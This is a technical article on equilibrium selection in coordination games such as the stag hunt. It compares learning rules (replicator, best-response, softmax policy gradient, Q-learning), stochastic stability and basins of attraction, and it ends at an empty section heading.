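# Which equilibrium learning agents settle on, and how far it can be predicted

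## Games with several equilibria and how agents learn to play them

Equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which stable outcome players will reach in a game that has more than one. For example, drivers could all keep left or all keep right, and either arrangement is stable once everyone follows it. Economists, biologists and philosophers have worked on the problem for decades. It has since become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because developers now train and run many agents together, such as programs that set prices, neural networks that play games, and groups of language models. These agents start with some behaviour and change it by trial, imitation or small steps towards higher reward. They may settle on any of the stable outcomes or on none.

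A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own action, and a strict equilibrium if any player who did so would be worse off. Players may also randomise, in which case an equilibrium specifies how likely each player is to take each action. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise, and many games have several.

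Classical game theory mostly neglected how players reach an equilibrium. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth attribute this to the assumption of perfect rationality, under which players can deduce the solution at once. Agents with limited reasoning have to reach it step by step, so predicting which equilibrium they reach requires knowing their adjustment rule as well as the payoffs.

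The problem is clearest in coordination games, where players can benefit from matching their actions in several ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two friends want to dine together and do not mind which of two restaurants they choose. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not, so the game has two strict equilibria, one per restaurant. A convention is one of several stable ways to coordinate, and it persists because everyone expects the others to follow it. The idea goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Another philosopher, David Lewis, revived it in 1969 and recast it in terms of game theory. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) formally defined a convention as the equilibrium that everyone expects in a situation with more than one equilibrium.

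### The stag hunt

The restaurants are equally good. In many games one equilibrium is better than another, and the standard example is the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave the game these payoffs:

| Payoff to a hunter | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
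|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who switches alone reduces their payoff from 4 to 3 in the first and from 3 to 0 in the second.

If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, stag has an expected payoff of 4p and hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only if p exceeds 3/4. When p is exactly 3/4, the two payoffs are equal, which gives the game a third equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4. This equilibrium is fragile because, in a large population, stag becomes the better action if slightly more than 3/4 of the hunters choose it, and hare becomes better if slightly fewer do.

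Two standard criteria select different equilibria in this game. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that its action is the better reply to an opponent who picks each action with probability one half. Against such an opponent, hare yields 3 and stag yields 2. Equivalently, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player who deviates alone loses more. That loss is 3−0 = 3 at the hare equilibrium and 4−3 = 1 at the stag equilibrium.

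Whether the two criteria conflict depends on the payoffs. Suppose that in a symmetric game action A earns a against A and b against B, while B earns c against A and d against B, and that both matching pairs are strict equilibria. Miękisz, in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, shows that A does better than B when the share of the population playing A is above (d−b)/(d−b+a−c). B is risk-dominant exactly when this threshold is above one half. If the payoff from a shared stag were more than 6 instead of 4, the threshold would fall below one half and stag would meet both criteria.

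Philosophers disagree about whether hunting hare counts as a convention. Lewis required that everyone prefer the others to conform, but a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does and so has no such preference. Young's definition is wider and covers both equilibria. It also suits learning agents better, because Lewis required common knowledge as well, with everyone knowing that everyone knows, and so on.

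### Four learning rules

In one model, members of a very large population meet at random in pairs to hunt, and a share x of them hunts stag. A stag hunter earns 4x on average and a hare hunter earns 3.

Under the replicator dynamics, an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With xᵢ for the share of action i, uᵢ for its payoff and ū for the population's average payoff, the rule is

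dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

For the stag hunt, this becomes dx/dt = x(1−x)(4x−3). The share of stag hunters, x, grows if it starts above 3/4 and shrinks if it starts below. Skyrms concluded that a population of hare hunters cannot switch to hunting stag under this rule, because hunting hare earns more when nearly everyone does it.

Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 for biological populations, but it also describes a standard learning algorithm, multiplicative weights, when the algorithm takes small steps. An agent using multiplicative weights holds a probability for each action. After each round it multiplies that probability by an exponential of the action's payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

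xᵢ(t+δ) = xᵢ(t)·e^(δuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ(t)·e^(δuⱼ).

Here δ is the step size. When δ is small, e^(δu) is close to 1+δu, so the new probability is close to xᵢ(1+δuᵢ)/(1+δū), which is xᵢ + δxᵢ(uᵢ−ū) plus terms of order δ². Subtracting xᵢ, dividing by δ and letting δ go to zero gives the replicator equation.

*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) derives the same limit from two other models. In one, types reproduce according to payoff. In the other, agents compare themselves with a random member of the population and copy whoever earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The paper also shows that the limit can mislead when steps are large. In two-action congestion games, where players do better by avoiding the crowded choice, the replicator dynamics always converge, but multiplicative weights with a large enough step become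 chaotic for almost all payoffs. This does not happen in the one-population stag hunt, where each round adds δ(4x−3) to the log-odds of stag, ln(x/(1−x)), so no step can carry the population across the 3/4 line.

Under the best-response dynamics, agents move steadily towards the action that is best against current play:

dx/dt = BR(x) − x,

where BR(x) is the best reply to the current mix. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) derives the rule by supposing that in each short interval a small fraction of the population switches to a best reply. In the stag hunt the share of stag hunters changes at rate 1−x above 3/4 and at rate −x below it. Only the sign of the payoff difference matters, whereas under the replicator dynamics its size matters too. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, treat the rule as the continuous form of fictitious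 play, an old procedure in which each player best-responds to the record of what the others have done.

Most modern agents learn by neither of these rules directly. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour by reward, and a policy gradient method does so by changing the agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward. The probabilities usually come from a softmax: the agent holds a score for each action, and an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Learning changes the scores. The score for stag moves at a rate proportional to x(1−x) times the payoff difference, and turning scores back into probabilities brings in x(1−x) a second time. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, obtain for two actions

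dx/dt = 2αx²(1−x)² × (payoff difference),

with α for the learning rate. Apart from the constant, this is the replicator equation with a further factor of x(1−x).

That factor is never more than 1/4, and it is close to zero for an agent that nearly always does the same thing. Suppose an agent hunts stag 1% of the time and its partner has just switched permanently to stag, so that the payoff from stag is now 1 higher than the payoff from hare. Ignoring constant factors, the agent takes 4.6 units of time to reach 50% stag under the replicator dynamics and 108 under the softmax policy gradient.

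Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found the same slow adaptation in a coin-matching game whose opponent played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. Once they gave the learner a useless extra action, its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even with a tuned step size, while that of multiplicative weights stayed constant. They fix this with a one-line change that skips the gradient through the softmax, which removes the extra factor.

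Q-learning works from estimates. The agent keeps a running estimate Qᵢ of what each action pays and corrects it by a fraction α of the error whenever a reward r arrives:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(r − Qᵢ).

In a common version it then picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Qᵢ/T). The exploration rate T sets how much it experiments: near zero it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, and at very high values it picks at random. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, show that in continuous time this is the replicator equation plus a term that pulls towards randomness. For the stag hunt, if all agents behave alike and after a change of time scale, it reads

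dx/dt = x(1−x)[4x − 3 − T ln(x/(1−x))].

It has been proved that two such learners with two actions each always come to rest when the exploration rate T is above zero, and that only one resting point remains when T is above a critical value. With the payoffs 4, 0 and 3, the critical value is about 0.28 and the remaining resting point is on the hare side. A designer who sets exploration above this rate therefore causes the agents to settle on the hare side, wherever they start.

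### One population or two learners

In a large population, x is a share of agents, each of whom may always do the same thing. Two reinforcement learners that train against each other form a different system. Each has its own policy, so the state is a pair of probabilities: x for one agent's chance of hunting stag and y for the other's. If they are independent learners, meaning that each maximises its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment, the replicator equations become

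dx/dt = x(1−x)(4y−3) and dy/dt = y(1−y)(4x−3).

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives both versions and notes that the single equation for symmetric games assumes that both players follow the same policy. A group of many reinforcement learners has features of each system, since every agent has a policy and policies vary across the group. Russell and colleagues therefore track the whole distribution of policies.

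Whether there is one policy or two affects where learning ends. An attractor is a smallest set of states that draws in every nearby path; it can be a point, a cycle or something more complex. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which a given learning rule leads to it. In the one-population stag hunt, all-stag and all-hare are both attractors, and their basins are the same under the replicator, best-response and policy gradient rules. Learning leads to all-stag if the initial share of stag is above 3/4, and to all-hare if it is below.

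With two learners, these rules are sure to agree only when both agents start on the same side of 3/4. If the first starts at 90% stag and the second starts below 3/4, hare has the higher expected payoff for the first and stag has the higher expected payoff for the second, so the result depends on which of them changes faster. Solving the equations with equal learning rates shows that the pair ends at stag if the second learner starts above 70% under the best-response dynamics, above 54% under the replicator dynamics, and above about 45% under the softmax policy gradient. The extra factor in the policy gradient slows the agent that is close to pure stag, which gives its partner more time to move toward stag. This favors the better equilibrium here, but it can't be relied on to do so in general, because the same factor also slows agents that are close to pure hare.

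### Three meanings of "select"

Writers on the subject use "select" in at least three ways, and some apparent disagreements come from mixing them up.

In one use of "selected", the selected equilibrium is where play spends most of its time in the very long run, when agents make occasional random mistakes that can move play from one basin to another. (A state that keeps a positive share of the time as the rate of mistakes goes to zero is stochastically stable.) A second use leaves out mistakes. Play starts at a random point and follows the learning rule until it settles, and the probability of each outcome is the size of its basin, weighted by how the starting points are distributed. In the third use, an equilibrium is selected if a training run of fixed length ends there. This last meaning is the one that matters to anybody who deploys the agents, but it is also the one the theory helps with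 least.

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, make much the same distinctions but divide time into four periods. In the short run the system hardly leaves its initial state, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run it may reach an equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one. History stops mattering only in the "ultralong run". Binmore and Samuelson warn that other economists call this last period the long run. They also show that for large populations and short time steps, their own noisy model behaves like the replicator dynamics over the long run but not over the ultralong run. The equation therefore can't be used to predict where play spends its time once shocks have had their effect.

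Training may stop before learning converges. With a partner now committed to stag, the agent that began at 1% stag eventually learns to hunt stag under both the replicator dynamics and the softmax policy gradient. After 50 units of time, though, the replicator learner hunts stag almost always, while the policy gradient learner does so only about 2% of the time. If training stopped then, an observer would report that the first had selected stag and the second hare.

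Researchers have defended five answers to the question of where learning agents end up:

1. They end at the outcome most robust to mistakes, which in the stag hunt is usually hare.
2. They end at the equilibrium whose basin they started in, whatever its merits.
3. They end at the equilibrium that their learning rule was built to reach, so a designer can aim for the better one.
4. They may reach no equilibrium at all, and cycle or wander for as long as they learn.
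5. They end at the convention that their shared biases favour, as when every agent is a copy of the same language model.

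## The case that rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium

Once everyone plays a strict equilibrium, agents who always choose a best reply never leave it. If they sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium is permanent, because eventually enough of them will err together to move the population into another basin of attraction. Some equilibria take more errors to leave than others. When errors are rare, this difference causes the population to end up spending nearly all its time at one equilibrium, wherever it began. In symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, that equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

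Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, supplied the central concept, stochastic stability. Biologists had been using the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a small group playing something else cannot invade, but this tests a strategy against only a single disturbance. Foster and Young asked which states survive when disturbances never stop, and showed that these stochastically stable states can differ from both evolutionarily stable strategies and attractors. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, then studied a finite population in which more successful strategies spread and mutations can occur in every period.

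Young published a similar model in the same year. Ille explains in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* that Young's agents do not see what the whole population is doing. Each agent draws a sample from a limited memory of past play and chooses a best reply to it, but occasionally picks an action at random instead. An error therefore has an effect only if it appears in other agents' samples. The two models make the same prediction in symmetric games with two actions.

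### A hundred stag hunters

Suppose 100 agents play the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and 3, where stag is the better action if more than 3/4 of the population hunts stag. In each period, each agent plays a best reply to the previous period's shares with probability 1 − ε and takes the other action by mistake with probability ε. If the share hunting stag is exactly 3/4, the two actions tie and the agents return to the previous convention.

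Suppose all 100 agents are hunting stag. If 25 err, the population returns to stag in the next period. If 26 err, only 74% have hunted stag, so hare is the better reply and everyone switches to it. Switching back is harder, because when everyone hunts hare, stag becomes the better reply only if 76 agents err at once.

When ε is 0.1, the probability that 26 or more agents err in the same period is about 4 in a million, and the probability that 76 or more do is about 7 in 10⁵⁵. The population therefore takes about 240,000 periods on average to leave stag and more than 10⁵⁴ to leave hare. In the very long run, it hunts stag in less than one period in 10⁴⁸. Rarer errors strengthen this imbalance, because the first probability shrinks roughly as ε²⁶ and the second as ε⁷⁶. As ε goes to zero, the share of time the population spends at hare goes to one.

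The payoffs matter here only through the threshold. If the payoff from a shared stag were 5, the threshold would be 3/5. It would take 41 errors to move the population from stag to hare and 61 to move it back, so it would still spend nearly all its time hunting hare. If the payoff were 7, the threshold would be 3/7. It would then take 58 errors to move the population from stag to hare and only 43 to move it back, so it would spend nearly all its time hunting stag.

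### Resistance and rooted trees

With only two conventions, comparing two numbers is enough. Games with more conventions need a more general method, which *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes as follows.

A transition has resistance R if its probability is roughly proportional to εᴿ when ε is small, meaning that it lies between C₁εᴿ and C₂εᴿ for some positive constants C₁ and C₂. A transition that happens without errors has resistance 0. In the model above, one that takes 26 simultaneous errors has resistance 26.

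Each possible transition can be drawn as an arrow from one state to another. A tree rooted at state s is a set of arrows, one leaving each state except s, such that following the arrows from any state leads to s. The resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows, and the stochastic potential of s is the smallest resistance of any tree rooted at s. The theorem is that the stochastically stable states are exactly those with the least stochastic potential.

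In the stag hunt, every state other than the two conventions leads to one of them without errors, so the arrows out of those states have zero resistance. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at hare has one arrow with positive resistance, from stag to hare, and a total resistance of 26. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at stag has a total of 76, so hare has the lower potential.

A made-up example with three conventions shows why trees are necessary. The entries are the numbers of errors needed to move from one convention to another:

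| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | – | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | – |

The common summary that play settles on the equilibrium that is hardest to leave is correct for two conventions but can fail for three. In one example with three conventions, A takes five errors to leave, while B and C take one each. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at A has resistance 9 (one error from B to C, then eight from C to A), and those rooted at B and C have resistance 6, so A is not selected. The population often leaves B or C, but almost always for the other, and it rarely returns to A.

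Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction*, found that evolution is faster when it can proceed by small steps between intermediate steady states. As the error rate ε falls, the wait for a change that needs 25 errors at once grows as ε⁻²⁵, but it grows only as ε⁻⁵ if the population can settle in four intermediate states and each step takes five errors.

### Log-linear learning

So far all errors have been equally likely. In log-linear learning, an error is less likely the more it lowers the agent's payoff. In each period one randomly chosen agent revises its action while the others keep theirs. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the payoff from that action against what the others are doing. T has the same role as the exploration rate in Q-learning. Setting ε = e^(−1/T) puts the rule into the framework above. The probability of an action whose payoff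 is d below the best one is then of order εᵈ, so the resistance of a mistake is the payoff the agent loses by making it.

The main result concerns potential games, in which a single function φ, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Under log-linear learning in such a game, the stochastically stable outcomes are those that maximise φ.

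To see why, let a and a′ be two outcomes that differ only in one agent's action. The agent moves from a to a′ with probability proportional to e^(r(a′)/T) and back with probability proportional to e^(r(a)/T). The constant of proportionality is the same in both directions because the other agents' actions are unchanged, so the ratio of the two probabilities is e^((φ(a′)−φ(a))/T). If the share of time spent at each outcome is proportional to e^(φ/T), moves from a to a′ exactly balance moves from a′ to a for every such pair, so these are the long-run shares. As T approaches zero, the share of time spent at the outcome with the highest potential approaches one.

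The two-player stag hunt is a potential game. Its potential is 3 when both players hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag, and 0 when they do different things. The 3 and the 1 are what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium, so maximising the potential here selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. At T = 1/2, a pair of log-linear learners spends e⁴ (about 55) times as long both hunting hare as both hunting stag.

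If all the agents receive the same reward, however, that reward is itself a potential function, so log-linear learning selects the outcome that is best for everyone. The stag hunt is different because a hunter who catches a hare alone does not share the loss of the hunter left pursuing the stag.

Zhang and colleagues extend these results to games with many stages, where actions at one stage affect the situation at the next. In their reinforcement learning design, a critic learns how much each combination of actions is worth in each situation, counting future rewards, and an actor applies log-linear learning to those values as if they were the payoffs of a one-shot game. If the multi-stage game itself has a potential, the stochastically stable policies are the ones that maximise it.

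### The waiting time

The most practical objection is that a population may take far too long to reach the selected equilibrium. With 100 agents and an error rate of 0.1, a population playing stag takes 240,000 periods on average to leave it, which a computer can easily simulate. With 1,000 agents, 251 must err at the same time to end stag, and the average wait is about 10⁴² periods. A computer running a billion periods a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4×10²⁶. At this error rate, each additional 100 agents multiplies the wait by roughly 10,000.

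Reducing the error rate also lengthens the wait. With 100 agents and ε at 0.01, the wait is about 3×10²⁸ periods. This is awkward for the theory because its clearest predictions concern the limit as the error rate goes to zero, where the wait becomes infinite.

The problem also arises when agents copy one another instead of choosing best replies. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) analyses a model in which one randomly chosen agent compares itself with another and adopts the other's action with a probability that rises with the payoff difference, and copying occasionally fails. When everyone can meet everyone, a convention in this model lasts for about (1/K)e^(NS) periods, where N is the population size and neither S nor K grows exponentially with N. The convention's lifetime therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents,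 as in the best-reply model.

In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) accepted that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone else. But Ellison argued that many agents interact only with a few neighbours, and that evolutionary forces can then work quickly enough to matter.

The mechanism is easiest to see on a circle where each agent plays the stag hunt with its two neighbours. If one neighbour hunts stag and the other hare, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 3, so a single hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make hare the better reply. If two adjacent agents in a stag-hunting population hunt hare by mistake in the same period, they therefore keep each other hunting hare, and their outer neighbours join them in the next period. The cluster grows by two agents a period until it covers the circle. A cluster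 of stag hunters in a hare-hunting population shrinks by two agents a period, because the agents at its ends each have a neighbour who hunts hare and so switch to hare.

This changes the waiting times completely:

| Who meets whom | Agents | Error rate | What ends stag | Average wait for it, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 0.1 | 26 errors at once | 240,000 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.01 | 26 errors at once | 3×10²⁸ |
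| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.1 | 251 errors at once | about 10⁴² |
| Neighbours on a circle | 100 | 0.01 | two adjacent errors | 100 |
| Neighbours on a circle | 1,000 | 0.01 | two adjacent errors | 10 |

On the circle, a larger population gets its first cluster sooner because more pairs might err. The cluster then has further to spread, but other clusters start in the meantime, and hare takes over within a few hundred periods in either case. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, concludes that the speed of convergence in such models does not depend on population size. The result that So and colleagues reached for their copying agents is compatible with this. On a line, a switch can start from a "critical nucleus", a patch just large enough to grow, if the line is longer than a characteristic length.

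This reply is convincing for agents who have few partners, but it does not justify the prediction in general. Weidenholzer points out that once there are three actions, local and global models can select different equilibria if no action is a best reply whenever half of an agent's partners take it. Agents who imitate rather than best-respond can also reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

### Errors that depend on the situation

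Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, raised the deeper objection that the prediction assumes agents are equally likely to err at every equilibrium. Nothing in the theory justifies this assumption. How easily agents leave an equilibrium depends on how likely the necessary errors are, as well as how many it takes.

Their example is a game in which two agents who both choose action 1 get 8 each and two who both choose action 2 get 6 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Action 1 is the better reply only if more than 60% of the others choose it, so the equilibrium where everyone chooses 2 is risk-dominant, although the one where everyone chooses 1 pays more. In a large population, 40% of the agents must err to leave the action 1 equilibrium and 60% must err to leave the action 2 equilibrium. If agents err with probability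 εᵅ in the basin of the action 1 equilibrium and ε in the basin of the other, the action 1 equilibrium is selected whenever 0.4α exceeds 0.6, or α > 3/2.

The same thing can happen with the 100 stag hunters. Suppose agents in the hare basin still err one time in ten. If agents in the stag basin err only one time in a thousand, the two conventions last about equally long. If they err less often than that, the population spends most of its time hunting stag.

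Bergin and Lipman's theorem is much more general. For any long-run distribution that the process could have without errors, such as staying forever at one strict equilibrium, some set of small error rates that vary from state to state will produce almost exactly the same distribution. Any strict equilibrium can therefore be selected, whatever its payoffs and however small its basin.

The result holds only if the error rates in different states approach zero at different speeds. If stag hunters make half as many errors as hare hunters at every value of ε, the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected in the limit. I would not rely on this condition when thinking about actual agents, because an actual population has particular error rates rather than a sequence tending to zero.

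 In the stag hunt above, a hundredfold difference at a single error rate is enough to cancel hare's advantage.

Whether such differences are plausible depends on what the errors are. Bergin and Lipman note that most of the literature interprets them as experiments, and agents have less reason to experiment when already earning a high payoff. If errors are miscalculations, they should be more common in complicated situations. Bergin and Lipman conclude that a theorist who wants a prediction needs a model of why agents err, but they do not argue for any particular pattern of errors.

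The main reply is that mistakes are rarer when they lose more payoff. Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, trace this line of work to Blume and Peski, who showed that the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected under a broad class of rules in which a mistake never becomes more likely as the payoff it loses rises. Nax and Newton extend the result to agents who anticipate one another. Some agents respond to current play, others to the responses they expect, and so on to any depth. This can change short-run behaviour dramatically, but the long-run prediction stays the same. They also cite recent experiments with people that support the assumption about payoff losses.

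Log-linear learning shows why the assumption favors hare. Starting from all-stag, the first of 100 agents to switch loses 1, and each later one loses less, down to zero near the 3/4 threshold. The losses up to that point total about 13. Starting from all-hare, the first agent to switch loses 3 and many more agents have to switch, so the losses total about 113. Counting errors gave hare an advantage of roughly three to one (76 against 26), and weighting each error by the payoff lost raises it to nearly nine to one.

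So the disagreement is about what makes agents err less. At stag an agent earns 4 and would lose 1 by switching, while at hare it earns 3 and would lose 3. Stag is more stable if agents err less when they earn more, and hare is more stable if they err less when a mistake would lose them more. Among reinforcement learners, one that takes a random action a fixed share of the time errs equally often at both, and one that chooses by softmax over accurate payoff estimates errs less at hare. Both patterns favour hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. A learner that explores less when its reward is high could favour stag.

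The reply also has limits. Ille lets both the error rate and the size of an agent's sample depend on the potential loss, and finds that the original prediction holds in symmetric games but can fail when the two sides have different payoffs. Ille also points out that errors near the threshold reduce an agent's payoff very little, so they should be common there. If the two basins are about the same size, the population may hover around a mixture of actions and never form a convention.

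Another weakness is that, as Weidenholzer reports, Kim and Wong argue that adding actions nobody would choose on purpose can change which equilibrium is selected. For instance, give the stag hunters a third action, whistling, which always earns 0 and so is always worse than hunting hare. Suppose that a stag hunter who meets a whistler gets 400. One whistler among 99 hare hunters then raises the average payoff from stag to 4, against 3 for hare, and the whole population switches to stag. This switch takes only one error, while the reverse still takes 26. The prediction is again somewhat more robust when agents interact only with their neighbours. Weidenholzer finds that adding such actions does not change the outcome if these populations are large enough, and Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi argue that the model of errors stops mattering too.

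Binmore and Samuelson changed the source of the noise. Their agents are "muddlers" who do not reliably choose best replies, even without mutations. Occasionally, an agent compares its recent payoff, which includes a random shock, with a fixed aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the agent copies the action of a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of copying wrongly.

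This shortens the wait, because leaving an equilibrium no longer takes many simultaneous mutations. A single mutation can introduce the other action, and noise in the agents' reviews can then carry the population out of the equilibrium. It also changes which equilibrium is selected. Suppose that stag hunters and hare hunters aspire to a payoff of 3.5 and that the payoff shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a hare population, hare hunters fall short about 98% of the time and the occasional stag hunter practically always does. Agents therefore abandon both actions at nearly the same rate, and the share of stag can drift upwards by chance. Once everyone hunts stag, agents fall short in only about 2% of reviews, so the convention holds. With these numbers, the population spends most of its time at stag.

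Other aspiration levels and shocks lead agents to settle on hare, and Binmore and Samuelson give conditions for each result. They also let learning rules compete, and find conditions under which the surviving rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Even so, in their model, whether agents reach that equilibrium depends on the kind of noise as well as on the game.

### Training runs of limited length

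A training run ends after a fixed number of periods, so the relevant quantity is the chance that the agents leave their current convention before then. For 100 agents who all start by playing stag, each meet all the others, and err one time in ten, that chance is about 4% in 10,000 periods and 98% in a million. For 1,000 agents, it is negligible over either number of periods. Stochastic stability selects hare in all four cases.

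Small step sizes, which are common in training, make a switch even less likely because learners then respond to an average of recent play, and one unusual period hardly changes what they do. If each of the 100 agents responded to the average of the last ten periods, it would take 251 errors among 1,000 choices to move them away from stag, and the wait for a switch would be comparable to that of the 1,000-agent population.

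Designers also tend to reduce exploration as training proceeds. In the theory, time goes to infinity at a fixed error rate, and only then does the error rate go to zero. In training, the error rate falls as time passes, so play can get stuck at its current equilibrium. If the 100 agents start at stag with an error rate of 0.1 and halve it every 1,000 periods, the chance that they ever leave is about 0.4%.

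Over such horizons, a learning rule without noise may predict play better than the stochastically stable state does. Benaïm and Weibull (2003) studied when deterministic equations approximate noisy population processes well. In the stag hunt, the answer depends on the numbers above. Stochastic stability is useful for predicting the play of small groups that keep exploring and of agents who meet only their neighbours. A large, well-mixed population whose exploration fades will usually remain in the basin where its early play put it.

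## The case that the starting point decides

If large joint errors are too rare to matter, a population ends at the equilibrium whose basin of attraction it started in. On this view, an equilibrium is not selected merely because it is good or safe. A forecaster needs to know the basins and a probability distribution over starting points. The basins depend on the learning rule as well as the payoffs.

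### The stag hunt from random starts

With the same payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, and every starting point equally likely, a single large population settles on stag from 25% of starts, those where more than 3/4 of it plays stag. This share is the same under the replicator, best-response and policy gradient rules. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, restate why the first two rules agree. In a symmetric game with two actions, both increase whichever action currently has the higher payoff, and they differ only in speed.

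Two separate learners start from a pair of probabilities (x, y) in the unit square. Both start above 3/4 only 1/16 of the time, and they then reach stag under every rule. When only one starts above 3/4, the outcome depends on which agent crosses 3/4 first.

The best-response dynamics are the easiest to solve. Suppose x is above 3/4 and y is below it. Then dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = 1 − y, so the pair moves in a straight line towards the corner (0, 1). The line that passes exactly through the mixed equilibrium (3/4, 3/4) is

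y = 1 − x/3,

and pairs that start above it reach stag. Between x = 3/4 and x = 1 this adds a thin triangle of area 1/96 to stag's basin, and its mirror image adds another. With the 1/16 where both start above 3/4, the total is 1/12.

An agent can also follow the gradient of its payoff with respect to its probability, without a softmax. The first agent's expected payoff is 4xy + 3(1−x). Its derivative with respect to x is 4y − 3, so dx/dt = 4y − 3 and, by symmetry, dy/dt = 4x − 3. Adding these equations shows that x + y moves away from 3/2 at a rate proportional to its distance from 3/2. Subtracting them shows that the gap between x and y shrinks. The boundary between the basins is therefore the line x + y = 3/2, and stag's basin is the triangle above it, with an area of 1/8.

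For the replicator dynamics, dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves

(4x−3)/(x(1−x)) dx = (4y−3)/(y(1−y)) dy.

Since (4x−3)/(x(1−x)) equals 1/(1−x) − 3/x, integrating both sides shows that the ratio of x³(1−x) to y³(1−y) stays constant along every path. A path that ends at the mixed equilibrium must have a ratio of 1, so it satisfies

x³(1−x) = y³(1−y).

One solution is the diagonal x = y, along which the agents behave alike and move away from the mixed equilibrium. The other is the boundary, a curve from (1, 0) through (3/4, 3/4) to (0, 1). Substituting y = tx and integrating gives an area of 3(4−π)/16 for the starting points that lead to stag, or about 16% of the unit square.

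Separation of variables also works for the softmax policy gradient. Along the boundary between its two basins of attraction, 3/z + 1/(1−z) − 2 ln(z/(1−z)) has the same value at z = x as at z = y. By numerical integration, about 20% of starting points lead to stag.

| Rule for two learners | Boundary of stag's basin | Share of starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | y = 1 − x/3 for x above 3/4, and its mirror image | 8.3% |
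| Gradient ascent on probabilities | x + y = 3/2 | 12.5% |
| Replicator | x³(1−x) = y³(1−y) | 16% |
| Softmax policy gradient | solved numerically | 20% |

The shares rise down the table because each rule moves a nearly certain agent more slowly, relative to its partner, than the rule above it. Suppose the first agent starts at 95% stag and the second at 60%. Under the best-response dynamics, the second agent initially moves less than half as fast as the first, and the pair ends at hare. The second agent initially moves 1.3 times as fast as the first under gradient ascent, about 7 times as fast under the replicator dynamics and 34 times as fast under the softmax policy gradient, and in all three cases the pair ends at stag.

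Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated such an area for two replicator learners in a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. About 73.6% of starting points lead to hare, whereas earlier theory had established only that at least half do. Panageas and Piliouras also used constants of motion, like the ratio above, to determine where a given starting point leads without simulating the path, and extended the method to a star-shaped network in which one central agent plays with all the others.

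These percentages depend heavily on the assumption of uniform starts. If each of 100 agents in a single population starts by tossing a fair coin between stag and hare, the share hunting stag will be close to one half. The chance that it exceeds 3/4 is about one in eleven million, compared with 25% under uniform starts. Two softmax learners whose scores all start at zero begin at exactly one half and end at hare under every rule in the table. A uniform distribution is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the agents. Panageas and Piliouras use it for that reason and note that their method works with any other distribution. But a developer usually knows how the agents start, and that knowledge can matter more than the choice of learning rule.

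### Risk dominance and the larger basin

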